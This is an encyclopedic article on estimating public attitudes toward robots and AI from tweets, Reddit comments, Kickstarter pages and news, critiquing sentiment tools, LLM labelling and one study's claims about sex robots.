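# Public attitudes toward robots and AI as measured through social media and crowdfunding text

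## Reading attitudes from text that people have already written

Public attitudes toward robots and artificial intelligence (AI) include whether people would welcome a robot on a hospital ward or trust a chatbot with a medical question. Researchers have mostly studied these attitudes with questionnaires. Since the 2010s, some have instead collected text that people wrote for their own reasons, such as tweets, comments on Reddit and YouTube, project pages on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and newspaper articles, and used software to estimate how favourable it is.

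### Asked data and found data

In an opinion survey, the researcher chooses whom to ask, usually by drawing a random sample from a list that covers the population, and what to ask, using the same wording for everyone. *Attitudes toward robots* (Naneva, 2021), for example, summarises a 2012 European Commission survey in which 60% of EU citizens wanted a ban on robots in the care of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Readers of that figure can tell which question was asked and which population it describes.

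Getting people to answer surveys has become harder. Groves (2011) recalls in *Three Eras of Survey Research* that response rates in American household surveys were often above 90% between 1930 and 1960. They have since fallen a long way, and achieving a high rate now takes extra calls and visits. Citing figures from 2012, Matthew Salganik writes in *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research in the digital age, that more than 90% of the people sampled for a standard telephone survey may now fail to take part.

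Meanwhile, the internet was filling with text that researchers could collect for almost nothing. Groves, then director of the US Census Bureau, called such material "organic" data, a by-product of everyday life, and contrasted it with the "designed" data of surveys, which is collected with a use already in mind. The two kinds are also called found data and asked data. By 2016, rising survey costs and falling response rates were leading more analysts to use social media, according to the University of Michigan's *Assessing new ways to measure public opinion*.

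Found text is plentiful. *Emotional talk about robotic technologies on Reddit* (Savela, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) collected 3.4 million comments for the term "robot" alone. The text is also dated, so a researcher can go back and read what people wrote in the week of an accident or a product launch, whereas a survey can ask about an unforeseen event only afterwards (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019, *TED-On*). And it is unprompted, at least by the researcher. That matters more for robots than for most subjects, because few people have encountered an advanced one. Naneva draws on a theory from social psychology that people asked to judge a broad category judge whatever example comes to mind. If one survey respondent thinks of the Terminator and another of a robotic arm in a car factory, they answer the same question about different things. When someone comments under a video of a particular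 robot, it is clearer what they had in mind.

Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues (2019), in *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots*, call tweets "immune from the typical errors" of polls and questionnaires, in which the wording, format and order of the questions affect the answers. A tweet has no question wording to affect it, but something still prompted it, perhaps a headline or a friend's joke, and the researcher often cannot tell what. Even with no researcher watching, people may not write what they think, because their friends can see it. An interviewee quoted in the *Nonreactive* section of *Bit by Bit* admitted to having problems but said, "I'm just not putting them on Facebook."

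The larger drawback is that researchers did not select the people who wrote the text. Groves compares the internet to a typewriter on which an unknown set of keys is dead. Surveys miss people too, and more of them every decade, but survey researchers start from a list of the people who should have answered. They can count those who did not and give more weight to respondents who resemble them, though Groves acknowledges that this last step relies heavily on hope. Researchers who collect tweets have no such list. Which source is better depends on the question. In the *Big data* section of *Bit by Bit*, Salganik compares Twitter with the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and concludes that Twitter is better for tracking the world's mood hour by hour, and the survey for tracking slow changes in what Americans think.

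### Attitude, public opinion, sentiment and stance

An attitude is a person's lasting evaluation, favourable or not, of something such as robots or AI. Psychologists commonly divide attitudes into thoughts, feelings and behaviour, which can conflict. In Naneva's example, someone may believe that social robots are worthwhile yet feel uneasy about dealing with one. Because attitudes are inside people's heads, Salganik argues in *Asking versus observing*, a section of *Bit by Bit*, that researchers would still need to ask people questions even if they had a perfect record of behaviour.

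Public opinion is the distribution of attitudes across a whole population, including people who never post anything. McGregor observes in *Taking the Temperature of the Room* that for most of the twentieth century it was nearly the same thing as polling. Savela and colleagues object to equating the two. They argue that public opinion is more than a collection of individual opinions, because it forms in conversation, under the pressure of social norms, and a few voices can sway it. Researchers who want to understand it should therefore study the conversation. This is a good reason to read Reddit, but it doesn't justify using the average tone of Reddit posts to estimate how many people hold a view. If a few voices can sway a discussion, that is a reason not to do so.

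A text is different again from the attitude of its author. The texts that a study analyses make up its corpus, and researchers have measured two quite different properties of them. Sentiment is how positive or negative the wording is, whatever the wording is about. Stance is whether the text is for, against or neutral toward a target that the researcher has named. Consider an invented post:

> Some idiot kicked over the delivery robot on our street AGAIN. Disgusting. Leave the poor thing alone, it never hurt anybody.

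The post's sentiment is strongly negative, but its stance toward delivery robots is favourable. A program that counts angry words would wrongly classify it as hostile to robots.

The stance depends on the target, which the researcher picks. If the target were "people who attack robots", the same post would count as against. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the real example of a tweet insisting that pregnant women have rights, which is in favour of "legalization of abortion" and against the "pro-life movement". A text can also express a stance without any sentiment. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) uses the example "I'm voting for Joe Biden", which could come from an enthusiast or from someone who regards Biden as the least bad choice.

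Some text does not reveal its writer's view. Mohammad and colleagues asked people to judge tweets on five topics, and let them distinguish between a neutral writer and a tweet with no clue to the writer's view. The judges chose "neutral" for fewer than 1% of the tweets. When a study reports that much of the talk about robots or AI is neutral, this usually means that the wording is flat or that the text does not show what its author thinks, and neither shows that the public has no strong feelings.

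Sentiment carries some information about stance, but even perfect sentiment labels often give the wrong stance. Mohammad and colleagues tested this on more than 4,000 tweets that people had labelled for both. At least eight people judged each tweet's stance toward its topic (atheism, climate change, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton or legal abortion). Some months later, at least five people judged the sentiment of each tweet's language without being told the topic. The researchers then used the human sentiment labels to predict stance, as if a flawless program had produced them. For each topic, they matched positive and negative to "for" and "against" in whichever direction worked better. On a scale where 100 is perfect, this method averaged 53.1 across the five topics, compared with 40.1 for giving every tweet the most common stance label for its topic. When all the test tweets were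 pooled, the sentiment method scored 57.2 and the most common label scored 65.2.

Those topics come from American politics and religion, and people may well write more straightforwardly about a robot vacuum cleaner, where an angry review generally means a dissatisfied owner. But much of the talk about robots and AI concerns jobs, war and the care of the old, which are closer to politics. The confusion between emotion and opinion is also built into the tools. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) notes that the name of VADER, a widely used word list with rules for scoring text, refers to emotional valence, while its makers also describe it as a tool for opinion mining.

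### Who writes the text, and what for

Salganik advises researchers who use found data to learn as much as they can about who created the data and why. For text about robots and AI, the answers differ a good deal from one kind of text to the next.

Posts and comments come closest to what most people think of as public opinion, and most are written by private individuals. But people write them because the subject interests or annoys them enough to post or comment, and often in reply to something. In a 2015 study that Naneva describes, Omar Mubin and colleagues sorted the comments under YouTube videos of four robots, two real and two fictional (HAL 9000 and Astro Boy). A hostile comment under a HAL 9000 clip may be about the film's villain, and Naneva complains that we can learn nothing from it about the commenter's attitude to robotics in general.

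A crowdfunding page is a sales pitch written by the project's creator. It describes a robot that may not exist yet and asks for money to build it, so the wording is naturally favorable. The backers who pledge the money are a different group, and their pledges are evidence of what some people will pay for. Javaheri and colleagues count Kickstarter, along with Twitter, among the platforms "carrying public sentiments", but a little further on they accurately call Kickstarter's pages developers' expressions.

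Journalists decide which events become stories, and they write under editors and conventions that favour an even tone. They also quote companies, scientists and critics whose views are not their own. An archive of news articles is therefore a good record of what readers were given to read, but not of what they concluded from it.

Newspaper archives were also among the first corpora that researchers used for large-scale studies. In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published a study of thirty years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*. Javaheri and colleagues later studied tweets, Kickstarter pages and news, and Savela and colleagues studied Reddit. The tools changed over the same period. *Stay Tuned* distinguishes word lists with a score for each word, language models that researchers train on labelled examples, and generative models that label a text when given a description of the task.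 By 2023, Burnham could include GPT-4 among the options.

### Two questions for every study

Salganik suggests that anyone working with found data should first imagine the ideal dataset and then compare it with the one at hand. For public attitudes toward robots, the ideal would be something like a candid, dated statement about a specified kind of robot from each member of a random sample of the population. A corpus of tweets falls short of this in two ways, which match a distinction that Sen and colleagues borrow from survey methodology. Measurement errors arise when the attitude inferred from the text differs from the one the researcher wants to know, and representation errors arise when the people in the data differ from the population.

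Word lists, language models and human readers can all misread an attitude when they lack context. Burnham gives an example from a collection of tweets that people had labelled for stance toward Donald Trump. Two of the tweets supported the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision. Readers labelled one as against Trump, apparently because they knew he had fallen out with Univision, while the readers of the other apparently didn't know this and labelled it neutral. Talk about AI is full of similar references to companies, executives and recent scandals, which quickly become dated.

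Counting comments can misrepresent whose attitudes they express. The 27.8 million comments that Savela and colleagues collected came from 2.8 million accounts, an average of about ten each, so a tally gives more weight to people who comment often and leaves out those who don't comment. As Sen and colleagues warn, some accounts belong to organisations or automated programs and have no attitude. *Measuring Public Opinion with Social Media Data* (Klašnja, Barberá and colleagues, 2018) treats combining individual posts into a single figure for the public as a separate difficulty, but it is the same problem of who is counted and how often.

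Studies of existing text need to interpret it correctly and account for who wrote it, and doing one well does not make up for doing the other badly. Even a flawless reading of ten million comments describes only the people who commented, and a carefully balanced sample of writers is of little use if the program mistakes a defence of robots for an attack on them. A bigger corpus fixes neither problem. Both problems also affect studies that follow a corpus over time. If the average tone of posts about AI drops from one year to the next, people may have changed their minds, but different people may also have started to post, or the same people may have moved on to subjects for which they use angrier words.

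## How text becomes a score, and how far the scores match human readers

In most studies of found text about robots and AI, researchers choose search words, filter the results, score each text, turn the scores into labels such as "positive", and count the labels. The final percentage depends on choices at every step, and researchers have checked only some of those choices against human readers' judgments.

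### Search words and filters

Javaheri and colleagues searched with 238 keywords from different areas of robotics. Savela and colleagues searched Reddit for only six general terms: "robot", "AI", "automation", "bot", "intelligent agent" and "software agent". They left out brands and types of robot because any list of them would be incomplete. A complaint about a Roomba that uses none of the six terms is therefore missing from their corpus.

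Keyword searches also return irrelevant text. Savela and colleagues deleted 84,867 comments that mentioned the television series *Mr. Robot*, and 71,270 that matched "AI" because the writer had typed "AIN'T" in capitals. They also deleted identical comments posted by the same account in the same forum, which hardly shrank the "robot" corpus but cut the "bot" corpus from 47.8 million comments to 21.6 million. Some automated accounts on Reddit presumably mention that they are bots. Savela and colleagues warn against using the size of this corpus to measure how much people talk about bots.

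Deleting duplicate posts can hide how widely a post was shared. Wass, Wu and colleagues, in *Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era*, collected 786,750 English-language posts about AI and health from X (formerly Twitter) in 2023, and removing duplicates halved the collection. If a thousand people repost the same joke about a robot doctor, only one copy remains, although a thousand people thought it worth passing on. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to label the posts, which excluded several thousand explicit ones because the company's rules prohibit discussion of violence, illegal activity and adult content. These were less than 2% of the posts, but they probably differed in tone from the rest.

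### Scores from word lists

The simplest scoring tool is a lexicon. Nielsen (2011), in *AFINN*, rated 2,477 English words and phrases by hand, giving each a whole number from -5 to +5. Javaheri and colleagues wrote a program that splits a text into words, looks each word up in AFINN and in five other lexicons, and adds the weights, with separate totals for positive and negative words. They print one worked example, a tweet:

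> @BubbloApp: #AI is the Future - This happy robot helps kids with autism

The tweet's AFINN scores are 0.384615 for positive words and 0 for negative ones. Javaheri and colleagues do not explain the decimals, but 0.384615 is 5/13. The tweet has 13 pieces when split at the spaces, counting the username and the dash, and its total is five points if "happy" is worth 3 and "helps" is worth 2. The other pieces, including "robot" and "autism", score 0.

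Dividing by length makes short and long texts comparable, but the length includes items that carry no opinion, such as the username and the dash here. Without them, the same sentence would score 0.45. As Javaheri and colleagues describe it, the program also ignores word order, so "never helps" gets the same points as "helps". Javaheri and colleagues are right that the score matches the tweet's positive wording, but "happy" describes the robot and the tweet reads like an announcement, so readers can't tell what its writer thinks of robots.

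VADER deals with some of these problems. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate more than 9,000 words, abbreviations, emoticons and slang terms out of context, from -4 to +4. They kept about 7,500 terms whose average rating was not zero and whose ratings did not vary too widely. "Okay" has a weight of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" -2.5. Five rules then adjust the weights for context: negation, intensifying or softening words such as "very" and "kind of", capital letters, exclamation marks, and the word "but".

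VADER adds the adjusted weights to get a sum, S, and squeezes it into the range from -1 to 1:

compound score = S / √(S² + 15)

In "The book was good", only "good" has a weight, so S is 1.9 and the compound score is 1.9/√18.61, or 0.4404. The tool's documentation, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*, gives the same figure. In "The book was only kind of good", the softener "kind of" lowers the weight by 0.293, and the score drops to 0.3832.

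The formula does not adjust for length. A text with three words as positive as "good" has an S of 5.7 and scores 0.83, whether it has ten words or three hundred. Long texts contain more scored words, so they tend to score near one end of the scale. The documentation suggests breaking longer texts into sentences, but Savela and colleagues gave each comment a single score, and some comments ran to thousands of words.

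The next step uses the score to label the text. By convention, a score of 0.05 or higher is positive, -0.05 or lower is negative, and anything in between is neutral. The neutral band is very narrow. A sum of about 0.19 is enough to leave it, and a single "okay" gives a score of 0.23. In practice, a text is neutral only if it contains no scored words or its good and bad words cancel almost exactly. Savela and colleagues merged neutral and negative comments into one group for most of their analysis.

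The last step, averaging, loses more information. Wass and colleagues, for instance, count a positive post as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as -1, and take the mean. A crowd that is half positive and half neutral has a mean of 0.5, and so does one that is three-quarters positive and one-quarter negative, even though only the second is seriously divided.

### When the search term itself scores

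Because VADER's raters judged words in isolation, a search term can add its own score to every text that the search finds. Ten people who see the word "intelligent" by itself are likely to rate it as a compliment. If they gave it a weight of 2, about the same as "good", the sentence "An intelligent agent has sensors and actuators" would score 2/√19, or 0.46, and VADER would label this neutral definition as positive. Any weight above 0.19 would produce the same label.

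Savela and colleagues found that only 0.88% of comments with "intelligent agent" were scored as neutral, compared with 18.29% of comments with "robot". They took this to mean that people use "intelligent agent" less in casual or neutral talk and more in emotional discussion, which would be odd for a technical term.

Comment length could also explain the difference in neutral scores. The median "intelligent agent" comment had 242 words, compared with 38 for "robot", and a long comment is much less likely to contain no scored words. "Software agent" comments are a rough control because they are almost as long (a median of 208 words) and neither word in the term is obviously good or bad. Of these comments, 3.84% were scored neutral. Length could therefore account for most of the drop from 18% to below 1%, and the search term for much of the rest.

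The median scores, 0.84 for "intelligent agent" and 0.67 for "software agent", are consistent with this. Reversing the formula gives sums of about 6.0 and 3.5, and one extra complimentary word would add roughly the 2.5-point difference. People may also simply say nicer things about intelligent agents. Length does not explain everything, because "bot" comments were scored neutral about twice as often as "AI" comments even though the median "bot" comment was longer (88 words against 61).

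Rescoring the comments with the weight of the search term set to zero would settle the matter. This is easy to do because VADER, including the copy in NLTK, a Python library for language processing, reads its weights from a text file. Savela and colleagues report no such step. The same problem could affect any study that uses VADER on texts about AI. If "intelligence" also has a positive weight, a text that spells out "artificial intelligence" gets a better score than an otherwise identical text that uses "AI".

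### Clusters, trained classifiers and language models

Javaheri and colleagues used clustering instead of fixed cut-offs. Clustering sorts texts into groups without any examples labelled by people. Each of six lexicons gave a positive and a negative total for every text, and they rescaled these 12 numbers so that no lexicon would dominate. Each text then became a point in 12-dimensional space. They used k-means, which places a given number of centres at random, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

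The researcher has to choose the number of groups. Javaheri and colleagues tried every number from 2 to 10 and, for each, added up the squared distances between the points and their group's centre. That sum always falls as groups are added, so they looked for the "elbow", the number after which another group reduces the sum only slightly. This gave six groups for tweets, four each for Kickstarter pages and Google News, and three for Bing News. They then named each group "positive", "neutral" or "negative" based on its typical scores.

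The program groups texts with similar lexicon scores, and the researchers name the groups afterwards. If a sarcastic tweet gets the wrong lexicon scores, clustering puts it with other tweets that have the same wrong scores. Because Javaheri and colleagues clustered each source separately, the boundary between neutral and positive differs between tweets and news, so it is risky to compare the share of positive texts across the four sources.

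Two of the researchers read 180 tweets and sorted them by the kind of robot discussed, such as military or educational robots. Their agreement was high, at 83.9%, but it applies only to the kind of robot and doesn't show whether the tweets in the positive group were positive.

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, had crowd workers label Reddit posts about generative AI as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. They used 1,558 of the labelled posts to train several small language models, including RoBERTa, 223 to tune them and 446 to test them. A trained classifier can pick up the vocabulary of its subject, which a general lexicon cannot, but it needs new labelled examples for every new question. Pessianzadeh and colleagues had too few examples to train classifiers for 13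 finer categories, such as whether a post doubted an AI system's honesty or its competence.

Large language models need only a written instruction, which is why most recent studies use them. If the instruction names a target, the model labels stance instead of sentiment. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to label stance in 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT. A tweet counted as positive if it showed a "favorable view towards ChatGPT and its impact", and negative if it showed an unfavourable view or concerns.

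The wording of the instruction matters as much as the wording of a survey question. A teacher may love using ChatGPT but worry about its impact on cheating, and this instruction does not specify which view should determine the score. Terms also vary between studies. Wass and colleagues call one of their labels "sentiment", but define it as whether a post is positive, negative or neutral "toward AI", which makes it a stance label.

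### Agreement with human readers

The obvious way to check a tool is to have people label a sample of the texts and count how often the tool gives the same answer. This is its accuracy. Accuracy can mislead, because two raters who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Savela and colleagues checked VADER on 500 comments about robots and AI, each rated by more than 20 people. VADER and the average human rating agreed on whether a comment was positive in 61.4% of cases. Kappa was 0.224, which implies that chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so VADER scored about 11 points above that.

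F1 combines precision and recall for a single label. Precision is the share of texts given the label that fit it, and recall is the share of texts fitting the label that receive it. Suppose a corpus contains 80 hostile comments, and a tool labels 100 comments as hostile, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75, and F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. Accuracy can hide a tool's failure on a rare label. If 90% of posts are friendly, a program that calls every post friendly is 90% accurate, but its F1 for hostile posts is zero. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, with more weight for labels that are more common in the test sample.

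| Check | Tool | Texts | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutto and Gilbert | VADER | about 4,200 tweets and tweet-like texts | positive, neutral, negative | F1 0.96 |
| Savela and colleagues | VADER | 500 Reddit comments | positive or not | accuracy 0.61, kappa 0.22 |
| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 500 tweets | stance toward ChatGPT | accuracy 0.87, kappa 0.78 |
| Wass and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 150 posts | positive, neutral or negative toward AI | weighted F1 0.71 and 0.74 |
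| Pessianzadeh and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 446 Reddit posts | trust, distrust, both, neither | weighted F1 0.80 |

VADER's two results are the most striking pair. In Hutto and Gilbert's test, it did better than individual human raters, who scored 0.84 when each was compared with the average of 20. That result made VADER popular. But the test texts were short and on any subject, while the comments in Savela and colleagues' sample were longer and full of jobs, wars and films. A gamer who enjoys destroying killer robots will use violent words to describe it. A tool's accuracy on tweets in general is weak evidence of its accuracy on talk about robots.

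Savela and colleagues call their kappa "fair" agreement and consider the tool validated. They also report that 67.6% of VADER's scores were within 0.5 of the human average, which is a loose test on a scale from -1 to 1. A comment that people rated at 0.2 and VADER at -0.3 would pass. They also left the other four search terms, including "intelligent agent", out of the check.

Language models did considerably better than VADER did on the Reddit comments, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues reported the strongest result. They had first tried several ready-made sentiment tools, none of which reached an acceptable kappa. This fits the experiment by Mohammad and colleagues, in which even perfect sentiment labels often gave the wrong stance. But the tools may instead have failed because about a third of the tweets were not in English, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues say that such tools also struggle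 with several languages at once.

Their own check also has a weakness, because a single author labelled the final 500 tweets and they do not say whether this author saw the model's answers first. Earlier, an author and two assistants had independently labelled another 500 tweets, and their agreement was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for several raters. The model therefore appears to agree with one author better than the three people agreed with one another. The measures differ slightly, so the comparison isn't strict, but it suggests that 0.78 is a little generous.

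Wass and colleagues tested their models on far fewer posts. The 95% interval is 0.62 to 0.79 for GPT-3.5's score and 0.67 to 0.81 for GPT-4's, so the sample is too small to show that GPT-4 was better at this task. They compared four styles of instruction on the same posts that supplied the final scores, which tends to inflate the winning style's score. They used GPT-3.5 for the full collection because it was cheaper. On the narrower question of whether a post presents AI as trustworthy, GPT-3.5 scored only 0.61.

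Pessianzadeh and colleagues provide the most recent comparison, with 13 language models. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 0.80, without being shown any examples. The trained RoBERTa model scored 0.77, and with 446 test posts, the 0.03 gap could easily be due to chance. The choice of language model mattered more, as the weakest, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 0.62. Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably raise scores, and Mixtral's fell to 0.47.

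The average also hides large differences between labels. GPT-5.1 scored 0.89 on distrust and 0.84 on trust, but 0.60 on posts that expressed neither and 0.24 on posts that expressed both. It found only 15% of the mixed posts. A tool that rarely detects mixed feelings will make people look more polarised about AI than they are. The weak score on "neither" may matter even more, because GPT-5.1 gave that label to 41% of the full collection of 230,000 posts, more than any other label. Crowd workers gave it to 17% of the test and training posts.

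Some of this difficulty lies in the posts, because people also disagree about how to label them. Five crowd workers labeled each post, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.42. Pessianzadeh and colleagues dropped the 17% of posts on which fewer than three of the five agreed, and all five agreed on only a quarter of the rest. The tests therefore leave out the hardest posts, which remain in the full collection. Among the 13 finer categories, the models did worst on those that people had used rarely or inconsistently.

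### What errors do to a total

Errors usually don't cancel out, even over millions of texts. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 comments are truly positive, and that a tool recognises 65% of the positive ones (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly withholds the label from 60% of the others (its specificity). It labels 195 of the 300 positive comments as positive, but also 280 of the other 700. The study reports that 47.5% of comments are positive, when the true figure is 30%. With ten million comments, the result would still be 47.5%, with a tiny margin of error.

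These rates are invented but realistic. A tool with them would have an accuracy of 61.5% and a kappa of 0.21, almost the same as Savela and colleagues found when they checked VADER. They do not report VADER's sensitivity and specificity, so readers cannot tell whether their share of positive comments is too high, too low or about right.

Errors like these also make differences look smaller than they are. With the same rates, the tool would label 40% of comments positive in a corpus with no positive comments, and 65% in a corpus with only positive ones. If the true share rose from 30% to 50%, the measured share would rise only from 47.5% to 52.5%. A study could therefore find that people are evenly split and that their views barely change, whatever they are actually writing.

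Researchers who know a tool's error rates can calculate the true share from the measured one. In this example they would subtract 40 from 47.5 and divide by 0.25, which gives 30% again. But the correction magnifies any mistake in the error rates. If the tool's specificity were really 63%, the same 47.5% would correspond to a true share of 37.5%. A researcher who estimates specificity from 500 hand-labelled comments can easily be wrong by three points.

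Labels are least reliable for rare categories, and a model that scores well on a balanced test can still miscount them. Wass and colleagues tested their models on equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative posts, although GPT-3.5 labelled only about 9% of the full collection as negative. A hypothetical model that finds 80% of negative posts and wrongly calls 10% of the others negative would label 50 of their 150 test posts as negative and be right about 40. Among 1,000 posts of which 100 are negative, the same model would label 170 as negative, and 90 of those labels would be wrong.

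The arithmetic is harder still if error rates differ between the groups being compared. VADER may score a text higher for saying "intelligent agent" instead of "robot", and a language model may classify programmers' jokes more accurately than novelists' complaints. Error rates may also differ between periods. Rauchfleisch and colleagues drew their 500 test tweets at random from two months of discussion, during which the mix of people tweeting changed. One overall accuracy figure does not show whether the model classified the later arrivals' tweets as accurately as those of the first enthusiasts. To find out, they would have had to hand-label separate samples from the early and late weeks.

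## Robots in tweets, Kickstarter pages and news: one study of all three

Savela and colleagues studied only Reddit, and Wass and colleagues studied only X. Javaheri and colleagues used the same lexicons to analyze tweets, Kickstarter pages and news articles, to find out whether journalists and the public see robots in the same way. They also asked which kinds of robot people like or dislike, and how talk about robots had changed since 2011. They released a preprint in 2019, and a journal published a revised version in 2020.

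The study concluded that the public and the media both favour robots, and that people now see robots as social and household machines, not only as factory ones. It also concluded that sex robots cause the fiercest arguments but have about twice as many supporters as opponents. The evidence for these conclusions is uneven, and the one about sex robots rests on about 45 tweets.

### Four collections

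Javaheri and colleagues used their 238 keywords to search Twitter, Kickstarter and two news aggregators, Google News and Bing News. Twitter did not let them collect old posts, so their tweets date from 2018, while the other three collections mostly run from 2011 to 2018. They then discarded every item that contained none of the keywords. This removed only 99 of the 2,000 Kickstarter pages but about a fifth of the tweets, leaving 37,807 of 47,939. They don't describe removing duplicates, automated accounts or advertisements.

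The researchers gathered the data with software from eMentalist, an Austrian company. One of the seven authors, Elaheh Momeni, co-founded the company and became its chief technology officer in 2015, according to a Technikum Wien staff profile, *DI Dr. Elaheh Momeni-Ortner*. The preprint lists only Momeni's post at the University of Vienna. Nothing suggests that Momeni's role at the company affected the results, but outsiders can't check by repeating the data collection because the preprint does not list the keywords.

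The missing keyword list matters because the researchers' choice of search terms determined what the tweets would be about. By their figures, roughly a fifth of the tweets concern sex robots. That could mean Twitter users talked about sex robots a great deal in 2018, or that several of the 238 keywords were about sex.

### How positive each source was

Clustering the lexicon scores gave these shares:

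| Source | Items | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 37,807 | 42% | 48% | 10% |
| Kickstarter | 1,901 | 62% | 38% | no such cluster |
| Google News | 5,451 | about 30% | about 70% | no such cluster |
| Bing News | 11,473 | 26% | 74% | no such cluster |

The preprint's text sometimes contradicts these figures. It gives the positive share of Kickstarter pages as 62% in one place and 66% in another, and one passage gives the positive share of tweets as "nearly a quarter". The cluster sizes support 62% for Kickstarter pages and 42% for tweets.

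The share of a source counted as positive depends on how the researchers labeled its clusters. More than half of Kickstarter's positive pages are in one cluster, which holds 36% of all its pages and was labeled slightly positive. If the researchers had labeled that cluster neutral, Kickstarter would have been 26% positive, the same as Bing News. No human reader checked the boundary between slightly positive and neutral.

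The absence of a negative cluster is also weaker evidence than it seems. Javaheri and colleagues treat the centre of each cluster as representative of all its members. Every story has to go into a cluster, so if there are only three and none is negative, a story about a fatal accident with a factory robot will probably be counted as neutral. The news collections may contain hundreds of such stories, but too few or too scattered for k-means to put them in a cluster of their own.

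To validate the clusters, the researchers used the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. They report the result as "p-value<0.5", probably a misprint for the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups were the same, so half of all comparisons between identical groups would pass a threshold of 0.5.

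Even at 0.05 the test would prove little, because k-means creates groups that differ. In *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, Chen and Witten (2022) generated 2,000 datasets of 100 random points with no real groups, used k-means to divide each into three clusters, and tested whether the clusters differed. An ordinary test found differences far too often. Clustering one half of the data and testing on the other half did not fix this, because the second half's values are still used to assign its points to clusters. Chen and Witten tested averages, whereas Javaheri and colleagues used a test based on ranks, but the same reasoning applies. A significant difference between a "positive" and a "neutral" cluster confirms that k-means separated high scores from low ones, as it is designed to do.

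Javaheri and colleagues also say that the SentiWordNet lexicon performed worst because it did not separate the clusters well. But they had no correct answers to compare it with, so they could observe only that it disagreed with the other lexicons. If the others share a bias, SentiWordNet may be the more accurate one. The researchers count six lexicons but name only five.

The researchers conclude from these shares that the public is more positive than the media, which are "more neutral". But they count Kickstarter creators as part of the public. Without Kickstarter, the comparison is between positive shares of 42% for tweets from 2018 and about 28% for news items from eight years. It is plausible that the public is more positive, but the size of the gap is unreliable because the study clustered each source separately.

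The tweets also can't be treated as a poll, because they leave out people who would never tweet about a robot. Robohub (2015) reported on a survey that did include such people. It covered 27,801 people in the European Union in late 2014 and found that 64% felt positive about robots and that acceptance was falling. The 42% is a share of tweets, and many of the other tweets came from advertisers. When two of the researchers read a sample from the largest neutral cluster, 40% of their labels were "advertisements". If the sample is typical of that cluster, about 6,500 of the 37,807 tweets were advertising.

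### Do sex robots have twice as many supporters as opponents?

The preprint reports 4,546 supporters of sex robots and 2,367 opponents among the tweets. Javaheri and colleagues extrapolated these figures from 180 tweets, about 30 from each of the six clusters, which two of them had sorted by kind of robot. They multiplied the share of sex-robot tweets in each sample by the size of its cluster. They then treated the estimated sex-robot tweets in the three positive clusters as supporters and those in the negative cluster as opponents.

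The shares in the preprint can be turned back into counts. Two raters and 30 tweets make 60 labels per cluster, and every printed percentage matches a whole number out of 60. The 65% of the negative cluster that concerned sex robots, for example, is 39 labels out of 60. For the four largest categories the counts are:

| Kind of robot | Labels in the three positive clusters (of 180) | Labels in the negative cluster (of 60) |
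|---|---|---|
| Assistive | 51 | 7 |
| Sex | 51 | 39 |
| Humanoid | 33 | 3 |
| Interactive | 23 | 7 |

Because each tweet received two labels, the 4,546 supporters come from about 26 tweets and the 2,367 opponents from about 20.

In a sample of only 30 tweets, a share of 65% has a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 80%. The second rater's labels do not narrow it much, because the two raters read the same tweets and mostly agreed. The negative cluster must have held about 3,640 tweets, since 65% of that is 2,367, so the number of negatively worded tweets about sex robots could be anywhere from about 1,700 to 2,900. The same calculation for the positive clusters gives about 3,200 to 6,100, which is a little too narrow because the three clusters differ in size.

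After this correction, positively worded tweets still outnumber negatively worded ones by about two to one, but the ratio could be as low as 1.3 to 1 or as high as almost 3 to 1.

Positive tweets about sex robots outnumber negative ones by two to one, compared with more than four to one across the whole collection and about nine to one when the sex-robot tweets are excluded. By this measure, sex robots are the least liked of the commonly discussed kinds. The preprint is inconsistent about their popularity. In the results, they rank second among the positive clusters, behind assistive robots, but a heading in the discussion calls them the "most popular robots among the polarized tweets". In the raters' labels, the two kinds are tied at 51.

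The words "supporters" and "opponents" are a bigger problem than the sample size, because they describe stance and the clusters reflect only sentiment. The tweets about atheism that Mohammad and colleagues collected are an extreme example of the difference. In the training set, 60% used positive language, yet 59% were against atheism. Many religious people seem to argue against atheism by praising God. Similarly, a tweet mocking people who are horrified by sex robots could easily land in the negative cluster, and a cheerful joke about how ridiculous the robots are could land in a positive one.

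Some of the positive tweets may also have been marketing. Masterson, in *Constructing and Marketing Sexual Fantasy*, reviewed 1,016 tweets and Instagram posts by Realbotix, the technology arm of the doll maker RealDoll, and by its most prominent affiliate, who posts as Brickdollbanger. RealDoll released its first sex robots in 2017, a year before Javaheri and colleagues collected their tweets, and the company and its affiliates could use social media to promote them directly to possible buyers. The raters had a category for advertisements, but the counts show that each rater gave each tweet only one label. A rater could therefore have put a tweet selling a sex robot under "sex robots" instead of advertisements, and it would then count as support.

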